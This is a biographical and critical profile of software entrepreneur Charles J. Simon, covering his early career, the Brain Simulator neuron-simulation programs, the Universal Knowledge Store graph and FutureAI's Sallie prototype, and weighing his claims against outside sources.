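# Charles J. Simon: software entrepreneur, Brain Simulator developer and founder of FutureAI

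## Who is Charles Simon, and what did he do before founding an AI company?

Charles J. Simon is an American electrical engineer and software entrepreneur who works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can understand or learn any intellectual task a person can. He wrote *Will Computers Revolt?* (2018), a book about the future of such machines, and founded the company FutureAI, which he announced in 2019. He also develops Brain Simulator, a series of programs that imitate networks of nerve cells. According to his VentureBeat contributor biography, *Charles Simon, FutureAI*, his work also includes Sallie, a prototype artificial entity with vision, hearing, speech and movement. Before these projects, he worked on an early news website, equipment that records brain waves and tests nerves, and software for designing circuit boards.

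Much of Simon's thinking about AGI starts from the neuron, or nerve cell. A neuron accumulates electrical charge from its inputs. When the charge passes a threshold, the neuron emits a short pulse, called a spike, which travels along a fibre to other neurons. The connections between neurons, called synapses, differ in strength, so a spike may push one neighbour close to its threshold and hardly affect another. Simon described neurons in roughly this way on the software podcast Adventures in Machine Learning, in the episode *AGI, Neuron Simulators, and More with Charles Simon* (2022), which also contains the fullest account of his early career.

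Nearly all the information about that career comes from Simon himself, through the podcast, a few other interviews, press releases issued under his name, and short biographies attached to his articles and talks. Digital Trends' *Charles J. Simon* and the bookseller's listing for the 2018 book both call him "uniquely qualified" in otherwise near-identical sentences, so they are mostly one source. Another biography, on the conference-talk site Underline, credits him with two "unique Artificial Intelligence systems" without naming either. Trade magazines and official records cover some of the industries and companies in his story. They support parts of it but contradict one thing a host said about him.

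### Education and a computer made of relays

Simon told Adventures in Machine Learning that he began playing with computers in high school and then earned a degree in electrical engineering at the University of California, though he did not say which campus. He later earned a master's in computer science. His press releases list both degrees but give no university or year for either.

While still a student, Simon worked in Silicon Valley as a semiconductor test technician. The first chips of a new design often came back from the factory with errors, which technicians corrected by cutting metal lines on the chip's surface under a microscope.

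Telephone companies were then throwing out electromechanical relays, which are switches closed by electromagnets, and replacing them with transistors. Simon and several classmates built a working processor from the discarded relays. Each relay took 12 milliseconds to respond, because the magnetic field had to build up and the contacts had to move. Decades later he was still using that number. He said on the podcast that a neuron can fire at most about 250 times a second, or once every four milliseconds, which puts it much nearer to a relay than to a transistor. The comparison is loose, since it sets the delay of a switch against the recovery time of a cell, but the scale is right. The neuron is three times as fast as the relay, while a transistor that switches in a nanosecond is four million times as fast as the neuron.

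### Vectron Graphics and the 1987 book

Simon's first company, Vectron Graphics, made computer-aided design (CAD) software for printed circuit boards, which hold chips and the copper tracks joining them. According to a timeline in the trade magazine PCD&F, designers in the 1960s and 1970s laid out boards by hand. They stuck tape onto a drawing four times life size, and a precision camera then reduced it to make the manufacturing film. An experienced designer needed about two hours for each 14-pin chip or its equivalent.

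Simon noticed that the standard algorithms had very little to do with how those people worked. He named no particular algorithm, but he may have meant ones like the Lee maze router, which PCD&F lists in a 1970 product from the British firm Racal-Redac. The program divides the board into a grid. Starting at one pin, it numbers the neighbouring squares 1, their neighbours 2, and so on around any obstacle, until it reaches the other pin. It then follows the numbers back down to lay the shortest track. A person laying out a board with tape instead looks at the crowded parts and plans around them.

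Simon noted that computers have become so powerful that manual design has almost disappeared. This made him interested in bridging the gap between people and machines. One could as easily conclude the opposite, that a program doesn't need to work like a person to take over a person's job. That conclusion fits poorly with his later view that the brain is the place to look for designs.

*Charles Simon*, a promotional profile from the security news outlet HSToday, lists the Stanford Linear Accelerator, the electronics company Harris, NASA's Ames laboratory and the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas as buyers of Simon's CAD technology. It gives no dates or contract details, and it does not explicitly state that all four bought from Vectron.

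HSToday also calls Vectron one of the world's first CAD companies, and the podcast host said almost the same. The claim is hard to believe without a founding date, which neither gives. According to an online textbook from Ohio State University, Computervision was founded in 1969 and sold the first commercial CAD system to Xerox that year. PCD&F dates the start of CAD to the mid-1960s and counts roughly 25 vendors by the mid to late 1980s. Its timeline doesn't include Vectron. Such lists favour firms that grew large or were bought by larger ones, so a small supplier could easily be missing, and its absence is little evidence of whether Vectron sold to the customers named. But to be among the very first, Vectron would have to have been founded around 1970, and nothing in Simon's own account suggests a date that early.

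The firmest evidence from this period is Simon's book *Computer Aided Design of Printed Circuits*, which Abbot Foster & Hauserman published in November 1987. It is a 357-page hardcover, subtitled as a guide to evaluating, purchasing and using such systems. Such a guide would probably have helped buyers. According to PCD&F, companies at the time were designing boards by hand taping, on minicomputers, on workstations and on personal computers, and many thought CAD too expensive. The book shows that Simon was in the trade by 1987, regardless of Vectron's size or dates.

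It is less clear how many systems he built. The press release *FutureAI Startup Formed* (Simon, 2019) credits him with "two generations" of CAD, while *Technology Forecasting & Social Change* (Simon, 2020), a release from less than seven months later, credits him with three. Neither explains what a generation is. He was running an AGI company by then, so a new CAD product between the two releases seems very unlikely. The difference probably reflects another way of counting, or carelessness.

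### Brain waves and nerve tests

An electroencephalograph (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the head. Doctors use it in sleep studies and to diagnose epilepsy and brain injury. Early machines drew the signals with pens on a moving strip of paper and used reams of it. Simon worked on software for what he called one of the first paperless models. In AI Time Journal's *Interview with Charles Simon, CEO and Founder, FutureAI*, he described it as one of the first digital EEG systems. He named no manufacturer in either interview, so "one of the first" is again his own estimate.

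Recording by computer saved paper, but the greater benefit was that doctors could reprocess the signals later. A pen recorder fixes the filtering during recording, whereas a computer can store the raw signal for the doctor to filter again. The doctor can also add or subtract the signals from different electrodes, and a different combination may show where in the brain a seizure begins.

The software expanded to cover other neurological tests, including those for deafness and carpal tunnel syndrome, a compression of the nerve at the wrist. The hearing test best illustrates the method. A technician plays clicks through the patient's earphones while electrodes record the brain's response. That response is tiny and hidden by the brain's other activity, so the machine cuts the recording into pieces that each start at a click, lines them up and averages them.

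The recording after click number *i* is *x*ᵢ(*t*) = *s*(*t*) + *n*ᵢ(*t*), where *t* is the time since the click, *s* is the response and *n*ᵢ is the noise, meaning everything else. The response is the same each time, so averaging doesn't change it. The noise is as likely to be positive as negative, so it mostly cancels. If its typical size is σ and it varies independently from one click to the next, its typical size in the average of *N* clicks is σ/√*N*, so doubling the clicks reduces the noise by only about 29%. If the noise starts out 20 times larger than the response, the two are equal after 400 clicks. After 3,600, the response is three times larger than the noise, and a doctor can read it. This is why the test takes thousands of clicks, the number Simon gave.

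The response appears as a series of small waves as the signal passes from the inner ear along the auditory nerve and into the brain. If a wave is missing or late, the doctor can tell roughly where the fault lies. An electrode on the scalp picks up the combined activity of a great many cells firing together, so Simon overstated when he said that one could watch individual neurons fire this way. His broader point holds, because the averaged signal does follow a message from one stage of the nervous system to the next.

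The principle is simpler for carpal tunnel syndrome. Electrodes on the hand and arm measure how fast a signal travels along the nerve by timing it over a known distance. If the signal slows at the wrist, that suggests something is pressing on the nerve there.

Simon traced his interest in neurons to this EEG work. It left him wanting to know how they work and what they are good for, and in 1988 he wrote the first Brain Simulator. The EEG work must therefore have started by 1988, and it probably overlapped with the circuit-board years. In the podcast he describes it after his time at Microsoft, but the Microsoft job must have come later, because it involved a news site that took shape around the launch of Windows 95. Some words are missing from the transcript just where he changes subject, and they may have included a phrase showing that he was going back in time. It is unclear how long the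 EEG work lasted.

### Microsoft and MSNBC

Simon took jobs between running his own companies, and the longest he describes was several years at Microsoft. Microsoft had built MSN, an online service meant to rival America Online (AOL), and decided around the launch of Windows 95 that it had to embrace the web. The web had little that people wanted to read, so Microsoft set out to produce its own material. Its news service, MSN News, became MSNBC through a partnership with the television network NBC.

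Simon said he managed the effort to get the site running, which he compared to herding cats. The web team was on Microsoft's campus in Redmond, Washington, and the television studios were in New Jersey. General Electric, which then owned NBC, ran its computers on Unix and allowed Windows machines only by special permission, while Microsoft did not allow Unix machines in its offices.

The technical problem Simon remembered best was keeping updates in sync across servers. A busy site keeps copies of its pages on several servers and sends each visitor to whichever is free. If an editor posts a story and a new front page that links to it, the update may reach one server a minute before another. A reader who loads the new front page from the first server and clicks the link may then be sent to the second, which does not have the story yet, and get an error. Simon said the team had to invent a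 way to make content appear everywhere at once because none existed. He did not describe their solution, but the obvious ones are to copy the stories to every server before changing any links, or to load everything in advance and switch all the servers over together.

He also recalled that MSNBC quickly became the largest news site on the web and was one of the first sites to pass a million unique users in a day. He cited no traffic figures for either claim. His 2020 press release describes his role more modestly, listing MSNBC.com among the major software projects he "worked on", and HSToday describes him only as a Microsoft alumnus. Both descriptions are consistent with his having managed the project but do not confirm it.

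### GiftCertificates.com

On the podcast, host Michael Burke introduced Simon as the founder of GiftCertificates.com, "which was then sold to AOL", and asked whether anything was missing. Simon described his education and never mentioned the company. The claim is therefore Burke's, and the business records make such a sale very unlikely.

In November 2000, AOL signed a multi-year distribution deal with GiftCertificates.com that let AOL members buy certificates through a jointly branded site, according to Internet News' *GiftCertificates.com Lands Shop@AOL Deal* (2000). The company stayed independent afterwards. From Seattle, it brought a case in its own name over a misspelled web address, WIPO's *Giftcertificates.com Corp. v. John Zuccarini* (2003), in which it explained that the collapse of internet companies in 2000 had forced it to abandon a planned stock-market listing. According to Chief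 Marketer's *GiftCertificates Shutters Seattle Office*, it was still privately held and had 2004 revenue of $100.1 million. The investment firm Marlin Equity Partners bought it in 2010, according to GeekWire, and the rewards company Tango Card bought it in 2019. The story that the company was sold to AOL may have grown out of the distribution deal.

It is less clear whether Simon helped found GiftCertificates.com. HSToday calls him a co-founder, but trade press accounts of the company's origins don't mention him. *GiftCertificates.com Takes the Hassle Out of Shopping* (Mills, 1999) traced the company to 1-800-Present, a telephone business that began in 1997 and went online from a New York office for the 1998 holiday season. Internet News named Jonas Lee as the founder in its report on the AOL deal.

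Both accounts could be true. Internet News' *GiftCertificates.com* reported that the company had bought two rivals, Giftpoint.com and GiftSpot.com, by the time it was preparing its stock-market listing in 2000. People who started a company that later merged into a better-known one often call themselves co-founders of the better-known company. Internet News' *Giftpoint.com* names that company's co-founders as Doug Nielsen and Julie Mahlock, a brother and sister, but Simon may have co-founded GiftSpot. None of these reports names GiftSpot's founders, and the merged company's later base in Seattle, a short drive from Microsoft, would suit a founder who had just left Microsoft. This is a guess, and without a record of GiftSpot's founders, the evidence for Simon's part in the business consists of the promotional profile and a podcast introduction that got the sale wrong.

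## How does Brain Simulator work, and how has it changed since 1988?

Brain Simulator is a program for connecting artificial neurons and watching what they do. Simon told Adventures in Machine Learning that it works much like the logic simulators electrical engineers use to check a circuit before building it, except that it simulates neurons. The 1988 version handled only 1,200 neurons, too few for much calculation, and he put it aside for almost thirty years.

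He began Brain Simulator II in 2017. By then, he said, a desktop computer could hold a billion neurons. He announced it as a free, open-source project in the press release *Brain Simulator II Technology Comes to Life* (Simon, 2019) and launched it the following April, according to AIwire's *FutureAI Launches Brain Simulator II* (2020). A companion book, *Brain Simulator II: The Guide for Creating Artificial General Intelligence*, came out in May 2021, and version 1.0 of the software followed two weeks later.

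The Future AI Society (2024), the non-profit that supports the later versions, presented Brain Simulator III in April 2024. In *BrainSim3*, an early introduction to the code, Simon warned developers that it was "pre-alpha" and came from a much larger commercial project that had not yet been fully transferred. Brain Simulator III's successor, Brain Simulator Thought, was online by March 2026, with the first upload still in progress, according to the Future AI Society's introductory page, *Brain Simulator Thought*.

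The AI company GoodAI has a different program also called Brain Simulator. The two are easy to confuse because both run on Windows, use the programming language C# and put artificial agents in simulated worlds. GoodAI opened its program's public code repository in July 2015 and last changed it in April 2017, according to Ecosyste.ms.

### Neurons and modules

Simon explained in *Introducing Brain Simulator II* that the program's basic unit is an "integrate and fire" neuron. The neuron's charge runs from 0 to a threshold of 1, and each incoming spike changes it by the weight of the synapse, which can be negative. After firing, the neuron returns to 0 and does not respond to incoming spikes for about 4 milliseconds. A neuron whose only input has a weight of 0.25 therefore fires on every fourth spike.

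The order of the inputs matters to such a neuron. Simon contrasted it with the perceptron, the artificial neuron behind most machine learning, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. His 2022 KDnuggets article *Machine Learning Is Not Like Your Brain Part Two* describes a neuron with two inputs, weighted 0.5 and −0.5, that spike equally often. If the inputs alternate, the second cancels the first each time and the neuron never fires. If two positive spikes arrive before two negative ones, the neuron fires on the second positive spike. A perceptron that receives only the average spike rates computes a sum of 0 in both cases.

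More circuits become possible if the charge slowly leaks away. With an input weight of 0.9, a neuron needs two spikes to fire, and the second must arrive before the leftover charge falls below 0.1. The neuron therefore fires only when its input spikes fast enough. The leftover charge can also briefly store one bit, which a few extra neurons can read and write back before it fades.

Simon described these circuits in KDnuggets' *Machine Learning is Not Like Your Brain Part Seven* (2022), along with one that finds the direction of a sound. In that circuit, a neuron receives input from one ear with a weight of 1 and from the other with a weight of −1. It fires if the positive spike arrives first and stays silent if the negative one does. This conflicts with what he had written a month earlier in *Machine Learning Is Not Like Your Brain Part 5* (2022), that the charge cannot fall below 0 and that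 a neuron at 0 ignores negative inputs. Under that rule, the neuron fires whichever spike arrives first. The circuit works only if the charge can briefly dip below its resting level, as it can in many real neurons.

Users can also bypass neurons by putting ordinary code, called a module, behind any group of them. Simon estimated that the brain uses tens of millions of neurons to judge depth from two eyes, which a module can do with two or three lines of trigonometry. Version 1.0 came with more than 50 modules and applications, according to PRWeb's *Brain Simulator II v1.0 Release Adds Features to Speed Artificial General Intelligence* (2021). In informal notes that praise Simon's explanations of neurons, the programmer Ciro Santilli doubted that every part of the brain is worth simulating in neurons when ordinary code would be easier and faster, a point Simon had already largely accepted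 by including modules.

### From neurons to a knowledge graph

The Universal Knowledge Store (UKS), a knowledge graph meant to hold information from any sense, became the project's dominant module. Simon's main argument for a graph was how quickly people can use a fact in reverse. Someone who is told once that foo is a colour can immediately include foo when asked to name some colours. Simon thought this far too quick for the gradual weight changes of machine learning, whereas a graph only needs a link that runs both ways. His argument applies to learning that changes weights, but a language model can reverse a fact in its prompt without any weight change.

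Neurons can also hold a graph, but ordinary code does the same job with far less computing. A synapse carries signals in only one direction, so each item needs several neurons to support links both ways. Simon's version used eight per item.

The nodes of the UKS contain no data. The node for yellow gets its meaning only from its links to the word, to yellow things and to the idea of colour, and any label on it is for the programmers' convenience. When Sallie, the program's simulated entity, hears "mommy and daddy", she matches the sounds to a phrase node that links to three word nodes in order. Letters work similarly. Simon explained in AI Time Journal's *Interview with Charles Simon of FutureAI, Brain Simulator II* (2021) that the program stores a B as a set of strokes and the relations between them, so it can recognise the letter at any size or angle.

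Future AI Society's *BrainSim3*, the later introduction to Brain Simulator III, uses two dogs to show how the graph saves space. Suppose it holds four facts:

- Fido is a dog.
- Dogs have 4 legs.
- Tripper is a dog.
- Tripper has 3 legs.

If a user asks how many legs Fido has, the program finds no leg count stored under Fido, follows the "is a" link up to dog, and returns 4. For Tripper it finds a stored count of 3, which overrides the general rule, but Tripper still inherits everything else about dogs. With 20 facts about dogs in general and 1,000 individual dogs, the graph needs 1,020 links instead of 20,000, plus one for each exception.

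AI researchers have worked with inheritance in graphs since the 1960s, though the project's developers describe the UKS as "leapfrogging" other AI technologies. One old difficulty is handling an item that belongs to two classes with conflicting properties. A toy dog might inherit barking from "dog" and silence from "toy", and choosing the nearest fact doesn't resolve the conflict because both are one step away. The developers say the system can handle conflicting information but don't explain how.

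Some facts hold only under a condition, such as "Fido can play fetch if the weather is sunny". Brain Simulator III handles these with a clause, a separate kind of connection that joins two relationships. In Brain Simulator Thought, every link is itself a node (a "Thought"), so links can have their own properties. The newer program also searches for an equivalent or competing fact before adding a new one, and later prunes unneeded information.

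Small background programs, called agents, reorganise the graph. *Knowledge Graphs For Understanding* (2025), an unsigned article that appears to be Simon's, gives the example of an agent that finds that Fido, Rover and Spot all have tails and moves that attribute up to the general category "dog". If the user then adds a dog called Rex, Rex inherits a tail. This generalisation rests on only three cases and may be wrong, so the graph has to allow exceptions.

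### The case against backpropagation

Simon also moved to a graph because he could not get machine learning to work in realistic neurons. Most neural networks learn by backpropagation, which compares the output with the right answer and works backwards through the layers, changing each weight a little to reduce the error. Simon argued that neurons are too slow and imprecise for this, and that the brain cannot set a particular synapse to a particular weight.

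Neurons' slowness limits how finely they can express a number. In KDnuggets' *Machine Learning Is Not Like Your Brain Part 4* (2022), Simon allowed 4 milliseconds for each spike, so a neuron can fire between 0 and 10 times in 40 milliseconds and express 11 values. A hundred values would take 400 milliseconds, which is too long because a signal has to pass through several stages of neurons in the fraction of a second that a person needs to react. Backpropagation relies on differences much smaller than even a hundred values could express.

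It also relies on many examples. A standard training set of handwritten digits has 60,000 images. In *Machine Learning Is Not Like Your Brain Part One* (2022), Simon calculated that a person would need more than 16 hours to see them all at one a second, yet could learn ten new symbols in perhaps ten minutes.

Neurons can also represent a number by the gap between two spikes. This can carry the same 11 values in 14 milliseconds, but Simon noted that spikes can jitter by as much as a millisecond, which rules out finer steps. A group of neurons can represent a number by how many of them fire at once, as the nerves in a fingertip do for pressure. Simon dismissed this method because a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 dots in 1,000 colours would take a billion neurons, and the visual cortex has only 140 million. His calculation assumes that the brain stores every dot separately and gives each one its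 own thousand neurons. A much smaller group would be enough for most quantities, so his limit of 10 to 100 values is reasonable for one neuron but too low for the brain.

In one of his examples, 6 + 1 = 6 for neurons. One input spikes six times in 40 milliseconds and another spikes once, each with a weight of 1, so the receiving neuron should fire seven times. But it is unresponsive for 4 milliseconds each time it fires, or 24 of the 40, so there is a 60% chance that it misses the extra spike. If it responds to the extra spike and the regular spikes are evenly spaced, it is unresponsive when the next regular one arrives, so it still fires six times.

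The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the weights of 1. A real cortical neuron usually needs many inputs close together before it fires. Suppose that many weak inputs deliver a total charge of *I* per millisecond. The neuron takes 1/*I* milliseconds to reach its threshold and another 4 to recover, so it fires at a rate of

*f* = 1/(4 + 1/*I*) spikes per millisecond.

Six units of charge in 40 milliseconds then produce 3.75 spikes on average, and seven produce about 4.1, a difference that would show only over several time slots or neurons. The output isn't a sum, but it rises whenever the input does and levels off near a maximum, much like the functions that many artificial networks apply to their sums.

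Simon's objection about synapses is stronger. In KDnuggets' *Machine Learning Is Not Like Your Brain Part 6* (2022), he wrote that the only sure way to change a synapse is to have the neurons on both sides fire at nearly the same time. The synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens if the order is reversed. Setting a synapse to one of 256 levels could take 256 pairs of spikes, or about a second. The brain also can't look up the current weight, because any use of the synapse changes it. Simon suggested that a synapse effectively stores only a 0 or a 1. If a neuron sends a burst of five spikes, any weight above 0.2 makes the next neuron fire, and any lower weight doesn't. The exact weight then records only how important the memory is, or how easily the brain will forget it.

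Measurements of rat brains are evidence against purely binary synapses. Researchers studied cases where one nerve fibre forms two synapses with the same neuron, so both have received the same signals. The Kavli Foundation's *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought* reports that the two differed in size by only about 8% on average, although the largest synapses are 60 times the size of the smallest. R&D World reported that this allows about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits per synapse (2 to the power 4.7 is about 26), while Simon's proposal allows one bit. It also reported that a signal activates the next neuron only 10 to 20% of the time. The brain can evidently set a synapse's size with some precision, but transmission through it is as noisy as Simon supposed. These synapses came from the hippocampus, so the neocortex may differ.

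Neuroscientists share his broader view that artificial neurons are a poor likeness of biological ones. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), Mac Shine of the University of Sydney described neurons as living cells with DNA and specialised structures. Researchers still don't know whether the brain does something that achieves the same result as backpropagation. Simon compared the algorithm to a little man on the sidelines who dictates every weight, and asked what in the brain could play that part. In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues gave a partial answer by showing that a network can learn even if the error signals travel back along fixed, random connections. The brain would not need an exact copy of its forward wiring to send corrections, though it would still need some pathway to carry them.

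In *Machine Learning Is Not Like Your Brain Part 3* (KDnuggets, 2022), Simon also argued that backpropagation fails in networks with loops, such as the brain. Engineers had been training artificial networks with loops for decades by treating each time step as another layer. That method requires storing every step, which is easy in a computer but hard to imagine in a brain.

Simon is probably right that the brain doesn't run backpropagation in its textbook form, but that doesn't mean a machine shouldn't use it. He was willing to replace millions of neurons with trigonometry when that was quicker, and backpropagation could be another such shortcut. On the podcast he acknowledged that neural networks might achieve general intelligence, though he expected a graph to need far less computing.

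### How large and how fast is a brain?

Simon believes that a human-sized graph would fit on a large desktop computer. The neocortex, the part of the brain he associates with thinking, has about 16 billion neurons. He guessed that each node takes about 100 of them, to allow for redundancy, which gave an "absolute maximum" of 160 million nodes. The node he actually built uses eight neurons, which would raise the maximum to 2 billion.

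His conclusion can still hold after that correction. In the terabyte of memory he had in mind, 160 million nodes would get about 6,000 bytes each, and 2 billion would get 500, which still leaves room for some links. The more serious problem is that he assumes each neuron belongs to only one node. If a neuron can take part in many memories, dividing the number of neurons by the size of a group doesn't give a maximum number of nodes. Simon also checked his estimate by counting what people know: perhaps 40,000 words, 100,000 things and a thousand faces. That suggests a modest total, but it leaves out most of what people know without having a name for it, such as how a wet floor feels underfoot.

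He estimated the size of the program in a similar way. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes, and if 1% of it describes the brain, the design takes up 7.5 megabytes. A short program can still be very hard to work out, and Simon agreed that nobody knows what to write.

In August 2020, FutureAI reported that Brain Simulator II had run a billion neurons on a desktop computer and processed three billion synapses a second. For comparison, it said that neurons in the neocortex fire once every six seconds on average, producing about 2.5 billion spikes a second. "This machine exceeds the processing performance of the human neocortex," Simon said in the company's release, *Artificial Intelligence System Tops One Billion Neurons on a Desktop Computer* (2020).

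The two numbers measure different things, since each spike goes to many synapses. Simon's KDnuggets article gives about 10,000 synapses per neuron. At that figure, the neocortex would handle 25 trillion synapse events a second, more than 8,000 times as many as the desktop. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* cites 20 billion neocortical neurons with 7,000 connections each, which gives nearly the same result.

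FutureAI argued that most synapses are redundant or waiting to store a future memory, so a simulation can leave them out. The release put the machine anywhere from faster than the neocortex to a hundred times slower, depending on how many synapses are useful. The speeds would be equal if each neuron had only 1.2 useful synapses, but a brain with so few could hardly do anything. If the machine were a hundred times slower, the figure would still be only 120 per neuron. The test machine had 128 gigabytes of memory, which left at most 128 bytes for each neuron and all its synapses, so the simulated network must have been very sparsely connected.

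Larger projects show how much hardware a denser network takes. A simulation of a whole mouse cortex, which Dueweke (2025) described for the Allen Institute, had almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses and ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Its neurons were far more detailed than Simon's, so the comparison makes his program look better than it should. Markus Diesmann's team at Jülich in Germany is preparing a more comparable simulation, a spiking network of 20 billion neurons, about as many as in the human cortex. According to Futurism, the team is using JUPITER, a supercomputer with thousands of graphics processors.

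### Can a machine learn from words alone?

Simon said on the podcast that he found it "inconceivable" that a general intelligence could learn only about words. He argued that words refer to things in the world and that a machine has to move around to learn that the world has three dimensions, that objects persist and that causes have effects. The machine needs a body only while it is learning. Afterwards, its owner can switch the robot off and the knowledge remains, just as a blindfolded person still knows what seeing is.

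In *Charles Simon on Brain Simulator II, GPT-3 and AGI* (2020), Simon told AI Time Journal that the language model GPT-3 had remarkable abilities but no understanding, and that its output strayed from the topic. FutureAI's release that month listed things that any three-year-old understands and no AI did: objects fall down, round ones roll and square ones don't, and someone has to stack blocks before anyone can knock the stack over.

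Models trained by backpropagation answer such questions easily in late 2026. They also write working software and prove new mathematical theorems, and they learned to do so without a body. Many of them learned from pictures as well as text, so they do not show what a machine can learn from words alone, and answering questions about blocks is a different skill from stacking them. Still, Simon's prediction about what a machine could learn to do without a body was mostly wrong.

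It is harder to tell whether such models understand what they write. Simon's blindfold example suggests that knowledge can outlast the body that gathered it. If so, perhaps some of it can also pass to a machine through text, which would weaken any objection from Simon that these models have only absorbed the writing of people who had bodies. In 2021 he said that a machine with understanding could explain its input and its actions. Current models readily produce such explanations, but a good explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. A graph is easier to check, because anyone can trace the links from Fido to four legs.

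The project has since begun to use the technology he criticised. According to *Knowledge Graphs For Understanding*, the developers are connecting large language models to the UKS to translate everyday English into graph entries and supply hundreds of facts at a time, which would reach the graph only through words.

Brain Simulator itself has no comparable results. Simon's releases and articles report speeds and describe demonstrations, but give no scores on public tests. Outside assessments are hard to find, apart from Santilli's informal notes. At its release, version 1.0 worked with "a small number of objects and words".

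## What did FutureAI set out to do, and what did it produce?

FutureAI was the company behind Brain Simulator II. The name first appeared in 2018 as the imprint that published *Will Computers Revolt?*. In March 2019, Simon used the name to launch two sets of YouTube videos, one on how the brain works and one on Brain Simulator II. He announced both sets in FutureAI's *Creating Brains in Software Video Series on YouTube* (2019).

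Simon announced FutureAI on 14 August 2019. It was "privately funded", had already made more than twenty videos and aimed to "create and promote" AGI. A week later, he listed what the software would include: input from a camera, speech recognition, a synthetic voice and controls for a simple mobile robot with one gripper. Simulated worlds would imitate touch, collisions, temperature and smell, so developers could repeat a test exactly before trying it on a robot. He invited outside developers to help and promised a first version by the end of the year, but it came out in April 2020.

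Soon after that launch, Simon told AI Time Journal that he had founded FutureAI "to demonstrate and prove many of the principles outlined in the book". One principle was that the mind runs on a fairly small number of algorithms, repeated across billions of neurons. Another was that a machine must sense and handle objects to learn that they exist. He wanted to know whether a system that could play with blocks would learn to reason and plan as a child might, and whether those abilities would carry over to other tasks. Either answer would have been informative, but FutureAI did not report one in its later announcements.

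### Sallie in a simulated world

Sallie, the company's artificial entity, began as a character in a simulation. By August 2020 it could find its way through mazes and push objects to a chosen place. Simon told AI Time Journal that both skills used the same method, in which Sallie stored each experience as a situation, an action and an outcome. In a maze, the situation was a landmark, the action was a turn, and the outcome was the next landmark or the goal.

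Suppose Sallie once turned left at a red wall and reached a blue one, and another time turned right at the blue wall and reached the goal. The program can join the two experiences into a route from the red wall to the goal, even if it has never made the whole trip.

With a movable object, the situation was Sallie's position relative to the object's centre, and the outcome was how the object moved. A push at the centre only shifts the object, while a push to one side also turns it. Sallie tried different pushes, stored the results and used them to steer the object to its target.

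Simon expected the same three-part records to help with language, basic physics and even simple chess. He said the main difficulty was searching them efficiently for a past situation similar to the present one. FutureAI kept the problem small by using only a few kinds of objects and a few words.

In a maze with distinct landmarks, the program can easily tell whether it has been somewhere before. This is harder in a real kitchen, where the light changes, someone has moved a chair, and no two views are quite the same. A child has to learn which of those differences matter, but a programmer who supplies clear landmarks has already done much of that work for the machine.

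### A robot as a source of data

In May 2021, all of Sallie's input still came from simulators. Simon told AI Time Journal that robots would have to replace them. On Adventures in Machine Learning, he described the robot as "a sensory device for the AGI that we are building", rather than the product itself. A program on a central computer would learn through "mobile sensory pods" with several senses. Once it had learned enough, its abilities could be "cloned to static hardware", according to a passage by Simon quoted in Transform Industry's *Think like a child*.

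The customers would therefore be companies with existing products. FutureAI hoped to add Sallie's knowledge to voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri, customer service systems and other firms' robots. The plan made commercial sense because FutureAI would pay for the slow physical learning once and could then copy the result cheaply. But it assumed that what a pod learned by bumping into blocks would noticeably improve a voice assistant, which nobody had shown.

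In March 2022, FutureAI (2022) announced that Brain Simulator could now comprehend three-dimensional objects in a three-dimensional environment. The company wrote that Sallie could learn from the real world and show a basic understanding of physical objects, cause and effect, and the passage of time. It said it was still moving Sallie to a real robot. The announcement did not describe the method or any test.

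The company, which by then wrote its name as Future AI, launched Sallie as a prototype on 7 July 2022. Future AI said Sallie could see, hear, speak and move. It said Sallie could recognise objects, build an internal model of its surroundings, ask questions and follow directions, all without any initial information. It also said Sallie could draw conclusions about an unfamiliar object from a single example, without labelled data or backpropagation. Companies and individuals could sign up to test it in the last three months of the year.

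### What did outsiders see?

The best outside evidence of FutureAI's work comes from AGI 2022, a research conference held in Seattle that August. The conference proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues, 2023), record a full-day demonstration of Brain Simulator II and include a paper by Simon, "A Biologically Plausible Graph Structure for AGI". At least two reviewers read each of the 61 submissions, and the organisers accepted 31 as talks and 13, including Simon's, as posters.

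So people in the field thought his graph worth discussing, although the conference accepted nearly three quarters of submissions. Future AI was also a sponsor. The editors' preface mentions the demonstration but doesn't describe what the software did.

Sallie received less scrutiny. Pell's report for the trade site eeNews Europe, *Artificial entity thinks, learns like a person*, repeated most of the launch announcement and included no test of Sallie. In December 2022, when the beta test should have been under way, Future AI announced a new office in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The announcement listed Sallie as one of the company's "two products" but still called it a prototype, and mentioned no testers or customers.

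The following March, Future AI announced that AI Time Journal had again named it one of ten AI companies to watch, placing it directly after OpenAI. The magazine had interviewed Simon several times. Its contributor Sasha Cadariu praised Brain Simulator II for its simple interface and analytical capacity, but was more cautious about Sallie, writing that the company "believes that Sallie will be able to" understand objects, cause and effect, and the flow of time. The company had announced a year earlier that Sallie could already understand all three.

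Simon was more modest in his early notes on Brain Simulator III, which the Future AI Society published. He described Sallie as living "in a simulated world", with connections for cameras, microphones and robots available for later use. The simplest explanation is that Sallie did solve mazes and push objects in simulation, FutureAI had some kind of working robot, and the broader understanding was still a hope. The company doesn't seem to have published any results from the beta test or named a customer.

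### Who paid for it?

Simon said in 2020 that a "non-for-profit development company" was the best way to do such long-term work. In January 2022, however, FutureAI (2022) announced that it had raised $2 million in an "initial funding round" to expand its team and speed up work on its algorithms. Two months later, it called the money "private investment".

An American non-profit has no owners and cannot sell shares. It can accept gifts, grants and loans, but those are rarely called a funding round. Perhaps the company changed its legal form, or perhaps Simon only meant that it wouldn't try to make a profit for some years. In his notes on Brain Simulator III he called the earlier project a "commercial endeavor", so he evidently came to see it as a business.

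FutureAI didn't name its investors, and FinSMEs (2022), a site that covers startup funding, reported that the backers were undisclosed. But raising.fi's *FutureAI*, an entry in a funding database, lists an equity round with Charles J. Simon as lead investor. He may plausibly have funded his own company, but the entry may also come from a misreading of the FinSMEs report. That report contains the words "Led by Charles J. Simon, founder and CEO", and in funding news "led by" usually introduces the main investor. The database also dates the round to 13 January, the day FinSMEs published its report, although FutureAI had announced the money a day earlier. The word "equity" is doubtful too, because FutureAI didn't use it in either announcement.

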